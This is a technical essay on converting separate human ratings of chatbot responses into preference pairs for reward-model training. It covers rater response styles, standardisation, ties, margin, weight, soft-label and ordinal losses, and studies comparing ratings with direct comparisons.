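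Kirk and colleagues used a slider partly so that they could turn ratings into rankings later. They also wanted to encourage subjective answers and let people express how strong a preference was. Ratings only show that strength if a 30-point gap from one person means roughly the same as a 30-point gap from another.

### How personal scale use changes the gap

Survey researchers call a person's habits in using a scale *response styles*. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content, some favour the ends of the scale and some stay near the middle. These habits are fairly stable. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies that found them lasting for a year, and the tendency to agree lasting for four years.

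Response styles also vary between countries. In one study, people in Greece, Italy and Spain agreed more and gave more extreme answers than people in England, France and Germany. De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, studied extreme answers among 12,506 consumers in 26 countries, and measures of national culture accounted for about 59% of the variation between countries. Such differences are a concern for an international dataset like PRISM.

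Response styles, or habits in how people use a rating scale, can create patterns that have nothing to do with what people think. In *Response styles in marketing research*, Baumgartner and Steenkamp used survey data from 11 European countries and found a correlation of 0.28 between scores for health consciousness and ethnocentrism. It fell to 0.02 after they corrected for response styles.

The earlier formula for pairing ratings included only a personal offset. To add scale use, suppose a person perceives a response as having quality q and reports

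rating = a + b × q, with b greater than zero.

Here a is the offset, or how generous the person is, and b is now how much of the scale they use. Generous raters, who are the closest equivalent of people who always agree, have a high a. People who favour the ends have a high b, and people who stay in the middle have a low one. For two responses,

gap = (a + b × q_A) − (a + b × q_B) = b × (q_A − q_B).

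Generosity cancels out, as before. Because b is positive, the order of the pair also stays the same, but the gap between the two ratings is proportional to b.

Suppose two raters both think A is an 8 and B is a 5 on a private scale from 0 to 10, and each reports a + b × the private score. The first rater, with a = 10 and b = 10, reports 90 and 60, a gap of 30 points. The second, with a = 46 and b = 2, reports 62 and 56, a gap of 6 points. If the developer requires a minimum gap of 10 points, they keep the first rater's pair and drop the second's, even though both raters prefer A by the same amount.

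A pair passes a minimum gap of m only if the rater perceives a difference in quality of at least m/b, which is 1 for the first rater and 5 for the second. If the differences they perceive are spread evenly between 0 and 6, five sixths of the first rater's pairs will pass, but only one sixth of the second's. The first rater's opinions then count five times as much in the training data, only because that rater moves the slider further for the same perceived difference. Where such habits differ by country, a fixed minimum gap also changes how much weight each country's raters get.

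The fixed minimum is easier to defend if the noise in ratings comes from imprecise slider movements, because that noise is the same size for everyone and makes small gaps less reliable. With the 5-point error from earlier, the second rater's 6-point gap would be reversed about 20% of the time, and the first rater's 30-point gap almost never. If the noise comes from uncertainty about quality, it also grows with b, and the two gaps are equally reliable. Repeated ratings from the same people could help distinguish these cases.

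The formula also fails at the ends of the scale. The first rater would need to give a response with a perceived quality of 10 a rating of 110, but the scale stops at 100, so it gets the same rating as a response with a quality of 9. People who use the whole scale therefore give some very good responses the same rating even when they see a difference, while people who stay in the middle can still record it as a small gap.

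### Standardising within a rater

The usual remedy is to standardise each person's ratings:

standardised rating = (rating − the person's average) / the person's standard deviation.

Under the formula above, both a and b drop out. Suppose the responses our two raters have seen average 5 in perceived quality, with a standard deviation of 2. The first rater's scores then average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and the second's average 56 with a standard deviation of 4. After standardising, both raters give A 1.5 and B 0. A minimum gap of, say, half a standard deviation would treat the two raters equally.

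Standardising each person's ratings requires a good estimate of their standard deviation, which takes more ratings than many people give. With only two ratings, standardising removes all information about the size of the gap between them. The standard deviation of two numbers is the gap divided by √2, so the standardised gap is always √2, whether the ratings were 90 and 60 or 62 and 61. If the two ratings are equal, the formula divides by zero.

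Four ratings aren't much better. If a person's ratings follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation estimated from four of them will be between 0.27 and 1.77 times the true value 95% of the time. Two people with identical rating habits could easily get standardised gaps that differ by a factor of three. PRISM has about 49 ratings per participant, which would narrow the range to between 0.8 and 1.2 if the ratings were independent. Ratings of responses to the same prompt are not, so the range is somewhat wider.

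Survey researchers Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas similarly recommend measuring a response style with at least 5 questions per indicator in ordinary studies and 10 to 14 in studies about response styles themselves. Weijters and colleagues used 21, drawn from unrelated questionnaires to avoid mistaking real opinions for a response style.

That precaution is hard to copy with ordinary dialogue ratings. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and the average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models. Someone who gets similar responses every time will have a small standard deviation even if they use the scale normally, and standardising will exaggerate the trivial differences between those responses. A developer can avoid this by asking everyone to rate the same small set of responses, ranging from very bad to very good, and estimating a and b from those ratings. Where that isn't possible, a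 sensible compromise is to average each person's standard deviation with the whole group's, giving the person's own more weight as they rate more responses.

### Ties and unacceptable answers

When people rate responses separately, they can express a tie only by giving the same score twice. Some interfaces therefore also ask which response they prefer, with a tie as one of the options. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for written and spoken responses, asked this after participants had rated the responses on PRISM's hidden-number slider. A developer with both ratings and stated preferences can check whether a 3-point gap usually goes with a preference or a tie.

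Forbidding ties produces more pairs, but some of the labels will be arbitrary. *CARE* (2026) instructs an AI judge to call one response "slightly better" even if the two are very close. Under the same rule, a human rater with no preference would tend to pick whichever response is longer or came first. The developer can drop these pairs if the interface records the word "slightly", but can't distinguish them from clear preferences if it records only the winner.

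A tie can mean that two responses are equally good or that the rater doesn't know which is better. The distinction is worth recording because counting a tie as half a vote for each response suits only responses that are equally good. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found no significant difference between setting a slider to its midpoint and clicking "I don't know", but the result was too uncertain to show that people treat them as the same. The interface design did affect how often people reported being undecided.

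A rater may also think that neither response is acceptable. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,900 people in India compared recordings from seven speech-generation systems and could answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad" instead of choosing one. The two answers have the same effect in a Bradley-Terry model, because only differences between rewards count, so "Both Bad" can't lower both rewards. To use a "Both Bad" answer, a developer has to get a better response to the same prompt and pair it with each of the bad ones.

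Separate ratings already give some of this information, since scores of 12 and 8 suggest that both responses failed. But a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" doesn't mark where acceptable begins, and a generous rater may give 50 to a useless response. Asking raters whether each response is acceptable, yes or no, settles this and depends little on how they use the slider. It can also identify pairs whose chosen response is poor, which He and colleagues found to be worse for training.

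### One overall score or several attributes

Developers can ask raters for an overall score, separate scores on attributes such as accuracy and clarity, or both. An overall score gives one label per pair and lets the rater decide how much each attribute matters. If raters score attributes separately, the developer has to combine the scores, and very different responses can end up tied, as in the UltraFeedback example. Ties are more likely when the attribute scores are coarse. Sharma and colleagues' three yes-or-no scores, for example, add up to only four possible totals.

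Attributes are still useful for explaining why people prefer a response if the interface collects them for both responses in a pair. In PRISM, participants rated attributes only for the model they had scored highest in the first turn, so there are no attribute scores for the responses it beat. Participants could also mark an attribute as not applicable, which developers should store as a missing value rather than a zero.

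For every pair, Anand and colleagues collected an overall choice and comparisons on six attributes, such as expressiveness and background noise. They trained a program to predict the overall choice from the attribute comparisons, and it was right 86.1% of the time on languages it hadn't seen in training. Its errors may reflect noise in the judgements, or qualities that the six attributes miss.

Expressiveness and intelligibility influenced the predictions most, and noise and hallucinations (skipped words or unintended sounds) influenced them less. Anand and colleagues explain that most of the systems already did well on noise and hallucinations, so people had little difference to react to. A developer who reused those weights for worse systems would probably underestimate how much people dislike noise.

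The order of the questions can also matter. Anand and colleagues asked raters for their overall choice first and locked it before showing the attributes, to avoid overloading them and to stop them from rationalising their choice afterwards. PRISM also puts the overall rating first, with the attribute questions at the end of the conversation.

Asking for attribute ratings first has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A rater who has just judged accuracy is more likely to notice an error that a fluent answer hides, which helps if the reward model is supposed to learn accuracy. But the overall score may then turn into an average of the attributes the developer listed, and an unlisted quality, such as tact, may count for less than it would in ordinary use. *What Is Missing* goes further by deriving each score from a written critique of what the response lacks, so anyone can check why a response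 scored badly.

Locking the overall choice keeps later attribute scoring from changing it, but the choice can still affect those scores. Someone who has picked a recording may rate it higher on everything to stay consistent, which would make attributes look like better predictors of preference than they are. This could account for some of the 86.1%, but all of Anand and colleagues' raters answered in the same order, so their data can't show how much. A developer could measure the effect by having a random half of the raters score the attributes first and comparing how often the two halves choose the same response.

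## Using the size of the rating gap

In the running example, A (82) beats B (79) by 3 points and D (12) by 70, but a plain preference pair records both wins the same way. When the rating gap is larger, a developer can require a larger difference between the two rewards, give the pair more weight, or treat its label as more certain. A developer can also skip pairs and train the model to predict the ratings.

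Researchers designed most of these methods for direct comparisons in which raters say how much better one response is than another, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Applying them to the gap between two separate ratings requires extra assumptions.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Write d for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The plain loss is then −log σ(d). Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m inside this formula when they trained reward models for their Llama 2 chat models:

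loss = −log σ(d − m).

In *Llama 2* (2023), annotators picked one of two responses and labeled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* tested margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these labels, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, the loss treats a reward difference of 3 as a 50% probability, whereas the plain loss treats it as 95%. Using these margins assumes that a stronger label means a larger difference in reward, and that the size of this difference is the same for every rater and prompt.

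Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm, where it becomes a weight:

loss = −m log σ(d).

Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times. The only assumption behind the weighting is that strong preferences should count more in training. The reward difference doesn't have to reach any particular size.

Weights change what the model learns when people disagree. Suppose half the raters find A much better than B, and the other half find B slightly better than A. The plain loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal. With weights of 3 and 1, it is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by d = log 3, or about 1.1, and the model predicts that 75% of people would choose A. With margins of 3 and 1, the difference d is exactly 1. In both cases the reward mixes how many people prefer A with how strongly they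 prefer it, so σ(d) no longer estimates how often people choose A.

A soft label replaces the certain label with a probability p that people prefer the chosen response:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four levels of preference strength. Counting a tie as two half-votes is the same formula with p = 0.5. This approach assumes that stronger preferences are more probable.

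Suppose the reward model has the order right, with d = 1. The table shows the loss if the rater said "slightly better" or "much better", and the push, which is how strongly training widens the difference:

| Method | Loss, slightly better | Loss, much better | Push, slightly better | Push, much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
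| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

At d = 1, the soft label gives "slightly better" the higher loss but almost no gradient. A label of 0.75 includes a 25% chance that people prefer the other response, so its loss can't fall below 0.56 however well the model fits. The loss reaches that minimum at d = 1.1, or at d = 2.9 for a label of 0.95. If d goes past the minimum, training reduces it again, which never happens with a margin or a weight.

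Margins and weights give similar pushes at d = 1 but differ elsewhere. If the rater said "much better" and the model's difference is already 3, the push is 0.50 with the margin and 0.14 with the weight. If the difference is −3, meaning the model has the pair badly wrong, the push is 1.00 with the margin and 2.86 with the weight. So a margin keeps widening differences that are already in the right direction, while a weight concentrates training on serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage of weights, because a high loss on a correctly ordered pair may pull the model away from correct predictions.

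The gains from any of these methods have been small or inconsistent. On Meta's helpfulness data, accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin helped most on pairs labelled "significantly better" (from 79.1% to 80.7%) and slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. It also split the rewards into a high and a low cluster, which worried the researchers because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta later removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but it still filtered out pairs with similar responses, which has much the same effect as requiring a minimum rating gap.

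Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Margins did not consistently improve the reward models in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), soft labels reduced how much the model learned from wrong or ambiguous pairs but didn't help it tell similar responses apart. A margin helped with that a little, so the researchers used both. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses weights, citing Wang and colleagues' finding that weighting worked better than either the plain loss or the margin.

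### Predicting the ratings

A regression reward model needs no pairs. It learns to predict each rating, with

loss = (predicted rating − actual rating)².

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Every rated response is a training example, including responses with tied ratings and those with no other response to the same context.

Suppose a rater gives two responses 3 and 2, and the model predicts 2 and 1. The difference between the predictions is right, so no pairwise method could detect the error. A regression model gets a squared error of 1 for each response, so training raises both predictions. Its output also has a fixed zero, unlike pairwise rewards. Rewards from Wang and colleagues' best pairwise model ran from about −35 to 5, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to have been chosen or rejected. A developer who wants to discard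 every unacceptable answer could not pick a sensible cut-off from these rewards alone.

The drawback is that differences between raters no longer cancel out. A rating of 3 has to mean the same thing whether the rater is harsh or generous, and whether the answer is a recipe or a legal explanation. If generous raters tend to ask about cooking, the model will learn to score answers about cooking higher. Squared error also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

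Developers can combine the two kinds of training. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) adds grades for single responses to a pairwise loss to keep the reward model from overfitting. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model gives each response a probability for every possible rating, such as a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. These probabilities determine the chance that one response beats another, so developers can train the model on pairs alone. Labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for single responses then tie the ratings to absolute quality. Adding these labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model, so they are more useful for interpreting the ratings than for ranking responses.

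### Learning the thresholds from data

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers set margins, weights and soft labels by hand. The plain loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose between two responses, but no similar model explains how a rater picks "slightly better" over "much better". Without one, a developer has no principled reason to count a strong preference three times rather than twice, and must retune the numbers whenever the labels change.

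They propose *ordinal regression*, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a rater perceives the difference in reward with some random error and picks a label according to where the perceived difference falls among a set of thresholds. With three strengths in each direction and a tie, there are six thresholds. Call the positive ones t₁, t₂ and t₃. Then

P(slightly better) = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d),

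P(much better) = 1 − σ(t₃ − d) = σ(d − t₃).

The loss is −log of the probability of the label that the rater chose. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together.

With illustrative thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the same reward difference of 1, a "much better" label has a probability of 0.12, a loss of 2.13 and a push of 0.88. These match the numbers for a margin of 3 because the formula is the same, with the top threshold as a learned margin. A "slightly better" label has a probability of 0.24 and a push of zero, because 1 is the midpoint of the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. If the difference were 2, training on this label would reduce it.

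The method needs a way to stop the rewards and thresholds from growing indefinitely. Suppose the model places every training pair in the correct interval. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps every pair in the correct interval, but raises the probability of "slightly better" in the example from 0.24 to 0.46. Multiplying them by 10 instead raises it to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that in this situation the loss keeps falling towards zero as the rewards and thresholds grow, so no finite values minimize it. They add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, which also limits the rewards. When they left it out, the thresholds grew throughout training.

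They also had to choose whether to make the thresholds symmetric, so that "A much better than B" and "B much better than A" require equally large differences. Raters who compare two responses directly may favour one position on the screen. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. When the preference comes from subtracting ratings, the order of the pair is arbitrary, so symmetric thresholds are the natural choice.

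The experiments covered 12 combinations of three language models, two datasets of direct comparisons and two benchmarks. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the best average score in seven of them, ahead of the best hand-set method by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. In the other five it trailed by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Afsharrad and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the smaller leads may be chance. The results support their complaint about hand-set numbers in one respect, because a developer could not have known in advance which of the three hand-set methods to use. Weights did best in five combinations, margins in four and soft labels in three.

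Ordinal regression was better at predicting how strong a preference was. On held-out pairs, its prediction was within one level of the rater's label 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for fitting thresholds to a finished reward model. Ordinal regression also made fewer mistakes on one benchmark than the plain loss (282 instead of 433), and the average difference in reward on those mistakes was smaller (0.5 instead of 3.8). The smaller difference is hard to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds shrinks all the rewards, including the differences on pairs the model ranks correctly.

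Afsharrad and colleagues also moved training labels by one level, and performance barely changed even when they did this to every label. They explain that the thresholds absorb systematic biases. But all raters share one set of thresholds, so the method can't correct for differences between a rater who says "much better" readily and one who almost never does.

### Strength as the share of people who agree

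The objection about hand-set numbers is weaker for soft labels, because Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, model how people label responses. They turn each label into a number between 0 and 1 and assume that its average over raters equals the share of the population that prefers the response. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 article on a competition to guess an ox's weight. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

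Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. If raters can only choose a winner, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0. If they can also declare a tie, labeled 0.5, then 60% might choose A and 40% a tie. The average is still 0.8, but the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Each label is therefore more informative, and Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels limit how much a model can fit noise. In their experiments, reward models trained with finer labels were more accurate on familiar and new kinds of data, and including some tied pairs also helped.

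The weak point is the assumption that stronger preferences are more widely shared. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone would reject the answer with the spelling mistake, but a rater might call the other answer only "slightly better". A soft label of 0.75 would then be too low. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a numerical meaning, but raters must then predict other people's preferences rather than report their own.

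### Ranking preferences by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues avoid giving strength any numerical value. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts the pairs judged by one person from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. At the bottom of each list they add an artificial item with a score of zero, so that every chosen response must also beat its rejected partner. For two pairs with reward differences d₁ (the stronger preference) and d₂, the probability of the correct order is

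P = e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1).

With only one pair in the list, the formula reduces to e^d / (e^d + 1) = σ(d), the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so a dataset can mix pairs that have a known strength with pairs that don't. If the list has two pairs and both differences are 1, training pushes the stronger pair's difference up (+0.58) and the weaker pair's down (−0.15), which separates them.

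This suits ratings from people who use the scale differently. Multiplying all of someone's gaps by the same b doesn't change their order, so ResponseRank would treat a rater who uses the whole slider the same as one who stays in the middle. The method still depends on each person using the scale consistently, and it can't recover differences lost when ratings reach the top of the slider.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of direct comparisons with four annotators per pair. Using agreement among the annotators raised the score on a reward-model benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss. Using the strength annotators stated raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using response time didn't help. Stated strength was at a disadvantage because annotators could only choose "slight" or "clear", and pairs with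 the same label can't be ranked against each other. Rating gaps on a 100-point slider would produce far fewer such ties.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses direct judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. It applies a margin loss to the stronger pair and sets the margin to the reward difference the model currently gives the weaker pair. The margin is held fixed while computing each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

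### What a large gap can mean

If a rater gives two responses 90 and 20, the 70-point gap may mean that one response is much better, that the rater is more certain which one is better, or that other people would be more likely to agree. It may also come from a rater who habitually uses the ends of the scale. The bottom label in *Llama 2*, "negligibly better / unsure", combines the size of the difference with the rater's certainty, although a rater can be quite sure that a difference is negligible.

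| Method | Meaning of a large gap | What must hold for subtracted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Much better | Equal gaps mean equal differences in quality, for every rater |
| Weight | Much better or more certain | Pairs with larger gaps deserve more training |
| Soft label | More certain | The gap predicts how often people prefer the chosen response |
| Regression | Much better | Equal ratings mean equal quality, across raters and prompts |
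| Ordinal regression | Much better | All raters share the same thresholds |
| ResponseRank | Much better than in the rater's other pairs | A person's larger gaps reflect stronger preferences |

None of the methods is based on the possibility that a large gap only reflects a rater's habit of using the extremes of the scale, and only ResponseRank is largely protected from this effect. If gaps were used as weights, the 30-point gap in the earlier example would count five times as much as the 6-point one, although both raters perceived the same difference. Standardising each person's ratings first would reduce the problem.

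Strength and certainty often go together. Meta's annotators agreed with each other more often on pairs with clearer differences. Apple's graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data, and they tended to disagree where they also had difficulty judging the responses' helpfulness. This overlap may explain why methods with different assumptions produce similar results.

Developers also need to convert rating gaps into suitable units. If the 70-point gap between A and D were used directly as a margin, the loss at d = 1 would be 69 and the rewards would have to become very large. Dividing every gap by 23 gives A over D a margin of about 3, A over C 1.8 and A over B 0.13. For weights, dividing by the average gap of 41.5 gives A over D a weight of 1.7 and A over B only 0.07. Weighting therefore reduces the influence of pairs gradually as their gaps shrink, whereas a minimum gap excludes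 every pair below a cutoff.

Weighting pairs by their rating gap makes careless ratings more harmful. Wang and colleagues argue that weights offer some protection from labelling errors, because raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which get low weights. But if B is rated 79 and someone enters 12 for A instead of 82, B appears to win by 67 points. The wrong label then gets a weight of about 1.6 and affects training more than most labelling errors do.

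For soft labels, a developer can estimate p instead of choosing it. With the 5-point rating error from before, and assuming all real differences were equally likely beforehand, a 3-point gap would get a label of about 0.66. Gaps of 28 and 70 points would both get a label of almost exactly 1, so the labels would not reflect the difference between them. If p is meant to be the share of other people who would agree, the developer needs several people to rate some of the pairs, so that they can measure how often a second person agrees at each gap size.

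Chittepu and colleagues ran the closest test of subtracted scores, using an AI judge's scores from UltraFeedback rather than human ratings. They subtracted the scores in each pair and trained language models on the pairs with DPO, using the gaps as either margins or weights. A separate reward model scored the resulting answers higher than those of plain DPO 61.3% of the time with margins and 53.7% with weights. Accuracy at picking the chosen response rose by less than one percentage point in both cases. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge which of two preferences was stronger for a sample of the data. Excluding ties, its judgements matched the order of the score gaps 75.4% of the time. Training on those judgements gave a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for subtracted scores used as margins on the same sample. A developer with human ratings can run a similar check by showing raters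 two pairs they have rated, asking which preference is stronger, and counting how often that pair has the larger rating gap.

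## Whether converted ratings agree with direct comparisons

Converting ratings into pairs assumes that if someone rates one response higher than another when seeing each on its own, they would also prefer it when seeing both side by side. Researchers can test this by collecting ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses. Two well-known tests seem to contradict each other. In one, the two methods gave different results for 59% of pairs. In the other, rating gaps and preferences had a correlation of 0.90.

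### Ratings and comparisons from different people

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), preferences converted from ratings differed from direct comparisons in 59.4% of the human cases and 58% of GPT-3.5's (the paper's introduction swaps these two figures). The human judgements covered 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the two responses together and either picked one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's answers for each judgement and converted the ratings into preferences, counting equal ratings as a tie. They also had GPT-3.5 judge about 42,000 pairs both ways.

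Those totals count every mismatch, including cases where one method gave a winner and the other a tie. The paper's full results separate these cases from true reversals:

| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie only in the ratings | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie only in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

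The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of the human cases. In three quarters of the disagreements, one method recorded a tie and the other picked a winner. Some of these ties come from how the researchers processed the answers. They rounded average ratings to whole numbers, so averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would both become 5. GPT-3.5 could not call two responses equal. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order, which happened in 47% of pairs.

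The results are less reassuring for a developer who trains on converted pairs. After dropping ties in the ratings, the developer would keep 59% of the human-rated pairs. In direct comparisons of these pairs, 46% had the same winner, 30% were ties and 24% had the opposite winner. Excluding ties in either method, the two methods disagreed about the winner in 34% of the human-rated pairs and 38% of the pairs rated by GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

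Ordinary disagreement between people accounts for some of the mismatch between converted ratings and direct comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's direct comparison against the combined answer of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Converted ratings and direct comparisons agree 63% of the time under the same scoring, so changing the method altered the label about as often as changing the person did. This doesn't rule out an effect of the method itself, because one person's choice is noisier than the combined answers of three.

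The average rating gap was 1.28 points when the comparison reversed the ratings and 1.58 when it confirmed them. Unequal whole-number ratings differ by at least one point, so at least 72% of the reversals had a gap of exactly one. A two-point minimum, like the one Bakker and colleagues used, would have removed those reversals, but also at least 42% of the confirmed pairs.

People may also apply different criteria when they rate and when they compare. Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question, and neither response did so. Raters gave the first response a 4 and the second a 2, and listed the instructions that the second had broken. But two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle while the first was "kind of boring". The paper's abstract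 describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring dense answers and comparers favouring accurate ones, so the example doesn't show which criteria people generally favour in each format.

In another test, annotators saw both responses together but rated each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. When converted to preferences, these ratings differed from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as the direct comparisons did. Seeing both responses may therefore matter more than whether people rate or choose. But Bansal and colleagues did not collect a second set of separate ratings, so it is unclear how much two such sets would differ by chance.

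### Each method favours its own models

The choice of method also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, then had people judge the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared answers directly, answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and random Alpaca answers won 33.9%. When people rated the answers separately, the ratings-trained model did slightly better, improving on a random answer by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

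This experiment changed the loss as well as the data, because the model trained on ratings used regression. In a follow-up, both reward models were trained on pairs, one of them on pairs converted from ratings, and GPT-3.5 judged the results. The model trained on direct comparisons won by 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5 compared the results directly, but lost by 46% to 42% when it rated them separately. A developer who tests on only one kind of data, converted pairs or direct comparisons, may therefore conclude that the same kind is better for training.

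### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset Wang and colleagues used to test margins and weights, has both ratings and direct comparisons from the same annotators. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses and rated both on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then had to say which response was better, and whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

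Three to five annotators judged most tasks. Wang and colleagues coded the preferences from −3 to 3, kept the three most similar for each task, and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of tasks where those three labels were more than two points apart. For example, a task with labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the three most similar, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also excluded the 22% of tasks whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

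Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. Much of the increase follows automatically from removing the labels that differ most, so the raw figure is a better guide to how often a new annotator would give the same label.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings, with zero-preference tasks included. The rating gap was 3 or 4 points for 93.4% of the strong preferences and 1 point for 58% of the slight ones.

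Ties were again the main weakness. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can reveal differences that a five-point scale misses. But annotators were instructed to choose the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied, which may explain part of the result. Annotators who followed this rule would agree with each other even if they saw no other difference in quality.

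The published percentages imply that about 12% of tasks were tied only in the ratings and 7% only in the preferences. By Bansal and colleagues' measure, the two methods would therefore disagree on about a fifth of tasks, plus any reversals. Wang and colleagues don't report reversals separately, but with a correlation of 0.90 there can't be many large ones.

### Training on converted and direct pairs

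Wang and colleagues write that converted pairs worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry models in early experiments. They give no figures for those experiments, but they report two further tests in their appendices.

The main experiments used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score a chosen response above a rejected one. Wang and colleagues trained some models from scratch, meaning directly from a general language model, and others from a reward model that had already learned to predict the helpfulness ratings:

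| Training data and loss | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 | – |
| Direct comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Direct comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Direct comparisons, weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Converted pairs, weight | – | 92.9 |

Regression on ratings did about as well as the best loss for comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons worked best, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised the top score to 94.1. The reverse order scored only 92.2.

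Converted pairs added nothing to the ratings model, which scored 93.0 without them. This was a hard test for conversion because the model had already learned from the same ratings. Filtering may also explain why the direct comparisons did better. When Wang and colleagues kept the tasks with wide disagreement, the score for direct comparisons fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotation lowered it to 92.3, both slightly below the 92.9 for converted pairs. For each experiment, they reported the saved version with the best RewardBench score, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

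The difference was larger in the second test, which used DPO to train a language model. On AlpacaEval, the model scored 40.4% when trained on direct comparisons and 32.6% when trained on converted pairs, compared with 38.1% before DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it scored 52.8 with direct comparisons and 47.7 with converted pairs.

In both benchmarks, a GPT-4 model compares two answers directly. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, the scores were almost the same, 8.66 and 8.61. We would expect this from Bansal and colleagues' results if part of the advantage came from testing with comparisons. MT-Bench may also be less sensitive, since every model in the experiment scored between 8.2 and 9.0.

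### Why the two studies look so different

Bansal and colleagues' figure includes disagreement between two groups of people, one of which never saw the responses together, whereas Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both responses throughout. Someone who has just rated A a 4 and B a 1 is unlikely to then prefer B, so the correlation of 0.90 partly measures how consistent people are within one sitting, and it doesn't show that ratings given separately would predict a later choice.

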